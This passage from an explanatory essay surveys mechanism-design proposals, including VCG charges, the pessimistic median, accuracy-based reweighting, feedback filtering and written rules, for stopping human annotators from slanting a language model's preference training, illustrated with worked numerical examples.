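A developer usually adjusts how often a model gives each answer rather than choosing one answer outright. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to this case. In its setting, several groups, such as hospitals in one city, share a model and split the cost of training it. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider trains the shared model to maximise the total reward, minus the usual penalty for drift. Each group then pays the amount by which its report lowered the rest of that total.

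To apply their formula to Ana, Ben and Cara, suppose the model starts by giving A and B equally often and the penalty weight τ is $5. With all three reports, the trained model gives A 73% of the time.

| Annotator | How often the model would give A without them | What their influence is worth to them | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana ($30 for A) | 0.7% | $21.73 | $15.40 |
| Ben ($20 for B) | 99.3% | $5.24 | $3.85 |
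| Cara ($5 for B) | 88.1% | $0.75 | $0.41 |

Everyone pays something because everyone moves the model a little. If Ana claims $60 instead of $30, the model gives A 99.9% of the time. That is worth another $8.04 to her, but her charge rises by $9.58.

Cara's charge is about half of what her influence is worth to her. This is generally true of people with little influence, because the benefit of a small shift grows in proportion to its size, while the cost to everyone else grows with its square. The public-spirited annotator, who valued flipping her labels at $1,000, would therefore owe about $500 if she had the same influence under this rule, which is more than the $350 she could earn by labelling honestly.

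Sun and colleagues prove that if the provider charges nothing, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, most simply by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer. Under their charges, honesty is best for every group whatever the others report, and no group ends up worse off than if it had no model. They also show that, for the usual training penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty best can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If such a rule never has the provider pay a group, it must charge at least as much as theirs.

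To calculate the charges exactly, the provider has to train one extra model for each group, leaving that group out. This is feasible for five hospitals but hardly for thousands of annotators. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which adds almost no computation but weakens the guarantee. They also suggest stopping the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the provider paying the groups.

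Researchers tested the charges with two simulated groups and a version of Meta's Llama 2. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a model it preferred by overstating its size or by lowering its ratings of what the other group liked, but the charges cancelled the gain in every case. Reward models stood in for the people, so the experiment doesn't show how real annotators would react to being charged.

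### How the proposals put a price on caring

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider annotators who give each answer a probability showing how much they like it. In their example, the developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. One annotator gives the first answer 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. If she reports her preference honestly, the combined probability for that answer is 33%. If she claims 87% instead, it rises to the 60% she wanted.

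Park and colleagues propose choosing the combined figure that is closest to everyone's reports in total, and charging each annotator for how far she pulled it away from the others. They prove that reporting honestly is then each annotator's best choice, whatever the others report. They acknowledge that developers don't impose such costs today, but suggest that a government could impose them through taxes or that a company such as OpenAI could use negative payments.

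The proof assumes that everyone would pay the same amount to avoid a result a given distance from their own view. Suppose the developer measures distance by the square of the gap, which makes the average the best compromise. Nine annotators say 20%, and a tenth believes 60%. If the tenth cares as much as the formula assumes, she reports 60%. If she cares twice as much, she does best by reporting 93%, and if she cares half as much, 41%. The annotators who cause the most concern have unusually large stakes, so the charge is too small to make them report honestly.

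Sun and colleagues allow more variation in how strongly people feel, but they cap the value a group member can place on any answer at one unit, and they treat a unit of reward as worth the same money to everyone.

A more recent proposal infers the money values from comparisons, the kind of report most annotators give. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* is about allocating resources, and its example is a grid operator that asks households to shift their heating or laundry. Each household chooses between pairs of options. The operator uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate what each option would cost the household, then calculates VCG charges from the estimates. Honesty is only approximately the best strategy, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as households answer more questions, roughly halving when the number of questions quadruples.

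To use this method, the operator has to know how consistently each person chooses. If the better option is worth $1 more to one person and $10 more to another, but both pick it 73% of the time, an operator who doesn't know how consistent they are would think they cared equally. The paper assumes the operator already knows this. It doesn't test the method on language models, where annotators' values may also be much harder to express in money than the inconvenience of doing the laundry later.

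### Who would buy influence?

VCG gives the most influence to the people who will pay the most, and they aren't always the people who care the most. Suppose an annotator who earns $7.50 an hour and an expert who earns $111 would each give up eight hours' pay to get the behaviour they prefer. If both are honest, the annotator would claim $60 and the expert $888, so it would take 15 people on the lower wage to outweigh one expert. This is a poor way to choose a model's position on abortion if annotators are supposed to represent the public.

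VCG also depends on people being able to pay what they owe. If Ana had only $10, she couldn't pay the $25. If the developer waived the rest, anyone with $10 could claim that their preferred model was worth $1 million to them and get it.

A wealthy sponsor could fund an annotator openly. Suppose 10,000 other annotators would each pay $20 to keep a model even-handed, and a sponsor would pay $1 million to slant it. Under the version of VCG that picks one behaviour outright, one annotator could claim $1 million on the sponsor's behalf, and the sponsor would pay her $200,000 bill. That $200,000 would buy the whole slant without anyone having to lie, while in the worked case it would only make up the pay that annotators lost by flipping a tenth of the labels.

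The charge also leaves out anyone the developer didn't ask. If the slant harmed each of 1 billion users by one cent, they would lose $10 million in total, and the sponsor would pay nothing for it. Developers do ask some users. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes how ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Billing a subscriber would be easier than billing a worker, since subscribers already pay the developer. But most users would probably stop if answering cost them money.

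Groups can defeat the charges without a sponsor. Ben and Cara could each claim that B is worth $40 to them. B would then win by $80 to $30. It would still win with only one of their reports, so neither would pay anything. Ana would lose even though A is worth more in total. One person with two accounts could do the same. The limits that Sun and colleagues put on reports make this harder, but large groups could still split the exaggeration among their members.

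In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues say payments are often impractical in real applications and look for a training method that works without them.

### When annotators also know the facts

VCG gives people a reason to report honestly what they want. That suits annotators who hold what Coyne calls authority. But a developer that asks which answer is accurate wants evidence, and VCG gives annotators no reason to report their evidence honestly.

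Suppose only Ana knows whether A is accurate. If it is inaccurate, Ben and Cara would pay $20 and $5 to avoid it, as before. If it is accurate, they would each pay $5 to get it. Ana likes A's politics, and A is worth $20 to her either way. A is in fact inaccurate, so the developer should choose B, which is worth $5 more in total. If Ana says A is inaccurate, B wins. If she says it is accurate, Ben and Cara support it too, and A wins. She then pays nothing, because her charge depends on what the others are willing to pay, and her report changed that.

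The developer could stop Ana from saving money this way by charging the same price for A whatever she says about its accuracy. But no single price works both when A is accurate and when it is inaccurate, because Ana will buy A whenever it is worth more to her than the price, and her knowledge has no effect on what she does. A price of $25 is right if A is inaccurate, but if A is accurate, she turns it down at that price even though it would be worth $30 to the three of them.

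The problem remains if Ana cares somewhat about accuracy. Suppose A is worth an extra $10 to her if it is accurate. If she values A's politics at $20 and knows that it is inaccurate, she will pay up to $20 for it. She will also pay up to $20 if she values its politics at $10 and knows that it is accurate. The developer should choose B in the first case and A in the second, but Ana responds to any price in the same way in both.

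Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) show how general this problem is in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. Charges can lead to the best decision only if each person trades off the things they know in the same proportions as the whole group would. In the example, accuracy is worth $10 to Ana but $45 to all three annotators together, while the appeal of A's politics to her adds the same amount to her total and the group's. When people privately know several things, the proportions match only in special cases, such as when nobody's information affects what the outcome is worth to anyone else. The condition is much easier to meet when each person privately knows only one thing.

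In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) study a stronger guarantee, that honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others know. For almost all possible sets of values, the only rules that provide it choose the same option whatever anyone reports. A developer that followed such a rule would have no reason to consult annotators.

This result covers rules that choose one option with certainty, so it doesn't directly rule out training a model to mix its answers. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) also gives an example that avoids the result by weakening the guarantee, so that honesty only has to be best given what the procedure reveals about other people's reports.

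The developer is better off if annotators have only one thing to hide. If it already knows their stakes, it can deduct them, as Boutilier proposes, and pay for accurate forecasts. If an expert can check the facts, VCG can handle the preferences. But VCG is less reliable when people's values depend on what others know, even if each person hides only one thing. Chung and Ely (2019) note that the versions economists have designed for this case have other equilibria, most of which lead to worse decisions.

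Another option is to set the payments after people have experienced the result. According to *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004), the earlier impossibility results assume that people can't observe what the decision turned out to be worth to them, and efficient decisions are possible when they can. In the example, the developer could train the model and later ask Ben and Cara how much they had lost because of A. If Ana had lied about A's accuracy, they would report a $25 loss and she would pay that amount, so she would gain nothing by lying.

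Ben and Cara's later answers would change only Ana's bill, so they would have no financial reason to answer carefully. If they disliked her politics, they might overstate their loss. They would also have to notice that the model had misled them, and people who believe a false answer usually don't.

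## What can a developer do when pay is not enough?

A developer can reduce annotators' influence on the model by changing who supplies the labels or how it uses them, instead of raising pay or charging for influence. Most of these methods take no money from annotators and don't require the developer to know how much each one cares about the model.

### Why ordinary preference training rewards some lies

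*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators disagree, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins. The proof assumes the developer has unlimited labels and compares every pair of answers equally often.

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers. Forty-five prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to A, and everyone thinks C is the worst. If all are honest, A wins 45% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, an average of 72.5%. B averages 77.5%, the highest score. Now suppose 11 of A's supporters claim that C is better than B. B then wins only 89% of its comparisons with C, so its average falls to 72% and A gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer B.

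The 11 annotators can lie without the model giving them C, because C still scores far too low for a developer that optimises hard to use it. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that annotators who always pick the answer they prefer have no reason to lie, but their setup is different. Their model keeps facing choices between two answers and picks each in proportion to its labels, so the 11 would sometimes get C when the choice was between B and C. Paying for matches also deters this lie better than most. Nearly everyone prefers B to C, so a false label on that pair costs an annotator up to 50 cents, compared with 20 cents in the running example.

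### How one annotator can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues study annotators who care only about the trained model. They assume each annotator values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, such as warmth or detail, with her own weights. Each of k annotators labels n pairs of answers, and her labels are random according to the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator can lie by labeling as if she had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if lying never gives her a model she likes better in expectation, whatever the others report. The developer wants the model with the highest average value to the annotators.

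In the simplest example, answer A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, and answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. One annotator cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. A is worth 0.5 to each of them, and B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second, so the developer should choose A, which has the higher total value. But if the first annotator claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her. B then appears to have the higher total, so the developer chooses it and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

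Protecting the worst-off annotator doesn't prevent this. If the second annotator instead gives both features a weight of one half, A is worth 0.5 to her and B is worth 0.375. A developer that maximises the value to whoever gets least would choose A. But if the first annotator again claims to dislike warmth, the developer will switch to B to protect her.

One annotator who lies about their preferences can destroy almost all the value. Suppose nine annotators care only about accuracy and a tenth cares only about slang, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for slang and 1 for bullet points, which nobody cares about. A is worth 8.91 in total and B is worth 0.1. But if the tenth annotator claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 9, B appears to be worth 9 and the developer chooses it.

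This attack works only because she can claim nine times the weight that anyone else gives to anything. A developer could prevent it by limiting everyone's weights to 1, but then someone who really cared nine times as much couldn't show it.

### The price of ruling out every lie

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards voters for casting a false ballot, it must always elect the favourite of one particular voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show what a fully strategyproof training method must give up.

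The proof turns any election into a training problem, with an answer for each candidate and an annotator for each voter. Each annotator values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost nothing, with those small values following the order on her ballot. The answer the training method picks decides the election. If annotators can't gain by mislabelling, voters can't gain by voting dishonestly, so the theorem applies. The method must therefore either follow one annotator's preferences or only ever choose between the same two answers.

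A method that obeys one annotator can choose very badly. Suppose one of ten annotators ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. If the method obeys that one annotator, it picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth nearly 10. A method that can only choose between two answers may miss a third that everyone prefers, and the answer it picks may be worth almost nothing to any of them.

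Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard later showed that if lying never helps a voter under a random voting rule, the rule must be a lottery among rules that follow one voter's choice and rules that choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. Following one annotator's choice gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 10. A rule limited to two answers could pick the shared second choice, but if there are thousands of possible compromises, the two answers will rarely include the right one.

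With k annotators, a fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total. This is a worst case, and real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a strategyproof method that lets a randomly chosen annotator decide each question. They prove that it can lose almost all the possible value when a few people feel strongly and a large majority weakly disagrees. However, it lost only a limited share in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

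### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers without affecting the others. It could make the model warmer, for example, without making it less detailed. The developer then only has to decide whether to have more or less of each feature. Their method, the pessimistic median, has five steps.

1. The developer estimates each annotator's weights from her own labels.
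2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, which narrows as she labels more.
3. For each feature, it lines up the annotators' weights and takes the middle one. Repeating this for every combination of weights within the margins gives a range of possible medians.
4. It scores each model it could train using the median in that range that is least favourable to that model.
5. It trains the model with the best score.

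The median protects against exaggeration, as the following reports by five annotators show. Each number is one annotator's weight on warmth, and a positive result makes the model warmer.

| Reported weights on warmth | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 (all honest) | 0.6 | 1 |
| −20, −1, 1, 2, 3 (one exaggerates) | −3 | 1 |
| −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 (the fifth claims −3, not 3) | −0.6 | −1 |

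If the developer uses the mean, the first annotator can make the model colder by claiming −20. If it uses the median, her claim is already below the middle, so a more extreme one changes nothing. An annotator can move the median past zero only by making a claim on the other side of zero, which moves the median away from what she wants.

A group therefore needs more than half the annotators to control a feature, whereas 29% was enough to make peer-matching pay reward the wrong answer. But that majority can include people who sincerely agree with the group. If 45% of annotators honestly want a colder model, a sponsor only has to bribe another 6%.

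The method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to estimate the weights. An annotator with a weight of 0.1 might appear to have a weight of −0.1 after a few labels, so she has some reason to exaggerate in the right direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this doesn't make the model worse. With high probability, the most that an annotator can gain by lying is

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

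Here C is a constant, d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and κ is larger when the pairs she labels are less informative about the models the developer could train. Labeling four times as many pairs roughly halves the bound.

The second bound limits how far the trained model falls short of the best one:

C × √(d × log(k/δ)/k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the labelled pairs cover the best model. More annotators shrink the first term but increase the second unless each of them also labels more. If the developer buys 10 million labels and we ignore everything except k and n, the two terms balance at about 56 annotators with 178,000 labels each, or around a year and a half of full-time work at one label a minute. With the worked case's 1,000 labels from each of 10,000 annotators, the second term is above 300 before the other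 factors, so the bound guarantees very little. The method could do much better than its bound in practice, but the paper doesn't test it.

The first term also relies on the median being close to the mean when there are many annotators. This is true only if the distribution of weights has an equal median and mean, as it does when opinions are symmetric, though Kleine Buening and colleagues state it for any distribution without extreme outliers. If a fifth of annotators give a feature a weight of 10 and the rest give it −1, the mean is 1.2, but the median stays at −1 however many annotators the developer hires.

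Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this kind of disagreement with a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most customers slightly and hurts the poorer ones a lot. Taking the median would have the same effect.

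A developer could protect the poorer students by setting a minimum value that the model must have for everyone. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on a dataset of chatbot preferences, no annotator fell below the minimum, but the average value dropped, mainly because a few people needed protection. The minimum also depends on what people say harms them, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

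These guarantees also apply to the best model under the developer's estimates, which real training only approximates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that a trained model need not inherit the good properties of its reward model. As with VCG, "truthful" means that annotators report what they want, so if most of them want the model to favour their party, the median will favour it too.

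### Trusting annotators who have been right before

A developer that trains in rounds can give more weight to annotators whose earlier forecasts were accurate. In Hao and Duan (2024), *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, annotators forecast which of two answers customers will prefer. After each round, the developer learns what customers preferred and multiplies each annotator's weight by

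1 − α × (her average squared error),

where α is a small number. This is a quadratic score paid in influence instead of money, so an annotator who wants as much weight as possible does best to report honestly.

With five annotators and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α to about 0.12. An annotator who is always 80% sure, and right 80% of the time, has an average squared error of 0.16. One who always says 50% has an error of 0.25. After 100 rounds, the first has about three times the second's weight. Hao and Duan prove that the developer's average error approaches that of the most accurate annotator as the number of rounds grows. The error of a developer that weights everyone equally never does, because the developer doesn't learn which annotators are more accurate.

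They also find that the median does not keep annotators honest, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. This happens because the annotators they study each want the developer to use their own number, so they try to guess where the middle will be and can all settle on the same arbitrary answer.

Annotators with a stake in the model want weight so they can influence the model. Suppose an annotator is usually 80% sure and right 80% of the time, but in each round of 50 questions she lies on two political ones, claiming to be certain of an answer that only 30% of customers prefer. After 100 rounds, her weight is only about a fifth lower than if she had not lied. She can also lie freely in the last round, because she has no later weight to lose. The developer also needs to know which answer customers prefer in every pair, including answers the model might never give. Hao and Duan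 tested the method only with simulated annotators whose preferences were random.

### Filtering feedback from users

A developer can't fire or test the users whose feedback it collects. Cai and Li point out that the developer doesn't control what users ask, so it can't insert questions with known answers, and it can't make users answer the same question twice.

A developer can show users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. Careful users should choose the better model's answer more often than careless users, who choose it half the time. If careful users choose it 74% of the time and one user chooses it 62% of the time, the developer can estimate that she pays attention to half the questions and guesses on the rest.

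Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each labelled 50 pairs of answers, using a reward model to simulate careful judgement. Removing the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points. When both answers in a pair came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because careful users no longer looked different from careless ones.

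This method detects carelessness but not lying. If a user chooses carefully on 90% of questions but always picks the answer that favours her party on the other 10%, she chooses the better model 71.6% of the time. The developer therefore estimates that she is 90% attentive and keeps her labels, including the political ones.

### Choosing who labels

The simplest option is not to hire annotators with a large stake in the model, as Boutilier advises. But the people who care most may also know the most about how valuable an answer is. A developer that wanted annotators with no stake in the admissions chatbot would exclude low-income students. Since only those students need the grants, the remaining annotators could be honest and still make the chatbot worse.

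A developer could instead choose annotators at random from the public, as courts choose jurors. People with strong views would still be in the pool, but roughly in proportion to their share of the population, and a sponsor couldn't fill the pool with its supporters. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the public's view on an evenly divided question. Random selection costs more than using people already on a labelling platform, and the developer would have to train people who may never do the job again. People who care about the model are also more likely to accept the invitation, which brings back some of the bias. Most members of the public also can't judge medical advice or code very well.

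### Separating facts from values

In the running example, annotators choose the answer that is "more accurate and even-handed", which combines a factual question with a question of values. An annotator can slant her label and justify it by whichever criterion supports the answer she prefers. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and giving annotators a role suited to each. The developer could pay experts to check accuracy and ask a representative group what counts as even-handed.

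Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so the developer needs both kinds of label and has to decide how to combine them.

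Splitting the questions roughly doubles the number of labels the developer has to buy. The developer also has to decide what counts as a fact and how to weigh accuracy against even-handedness, so whoever makes those decisions gains influence. Annotators can still lie about facts, but an expert can catch them.

### Limiting each person's share

If the developer limited everyone to 100 political labels, the annotator who supplied 1,000 of the 100,000 political labels would have about 0.1% of the influence on political answers instead of about 1%. The developer has to set a separate limit for each subject because her share of the whole project was already tiny.

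Limiting how many labels each annotator can supply doesn't make honesty more attractive, because each false label still moves the model as much and costs the annotator the same pay. If 2% of annotators lie, about 2% of the labels will be false with or without a limit, but the limit makes it less likely that liars happen to supply a much larger share. With 100 annotators labeling equal amounts, there is a 5% chance that liars supply at least 5% of the labels. With 1,000, that chance is negligible. However, the developer has to recruit and train ten times as many people, and stop them from opening several accounts.

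The new annotators might be less skilled, but reward models tolerate random mistakes fairly well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that halving the average score gap between better and worse answers took random swaps of about 16% of labels for one reward model and 33% for another. Deliberate lies do more damage because they push in the same direction. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, swapping a random tenth of the labels leaves about 66 for A, and the reward gap between A and B falls from 0.85 to 0.66. If ten of A's supporters lie, only 60 labels favour A, and the gap falls to 0.41.

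Random checks against known answers help regardless of what other annotators say, but only on questions an expert can settle. Training methods designed to protect privacy add random noise and limit how much one person's data can change a model. They would also limit a single annotator's influence, though they can make the model less capable.

### Replacing annotators with written rules

A developer can also write down how the model should behave and have another model use those rules to compare answers. Anthropic calls its version constitutional AI. This removes most of the annotators, along with their stakes in the model, but it gives the people who write the rules much more influence than any annotator had.

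Suppose ten people write the rules with equal influence. Each has 10%, a thousand times the influence of the annotator in the worked case. Writing the rules her own way would be worth $1 million to someone who had that annotator's stake and weighted strangers at 10%. A payment for accuracy would have to be enormous to outweigh that.

Rules are easier for other people to check than labels. Fifty slanted labels are hard to spot among 10 million, but critics can object to a biased sentence in a short document before the developer trains on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar point about their own methods, which give power to whoever sets the weights, since ordinary RLHF already gives that power less visibly to whoever chooses the annotators.

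Specific rules are easier to check, but they can't cover every question. If a rule only tells the model to be even-handed about abortion, the model that applies it has to decide what that means. It will rely on its earlier training, which may include labels from annotators with a stake in the answer.
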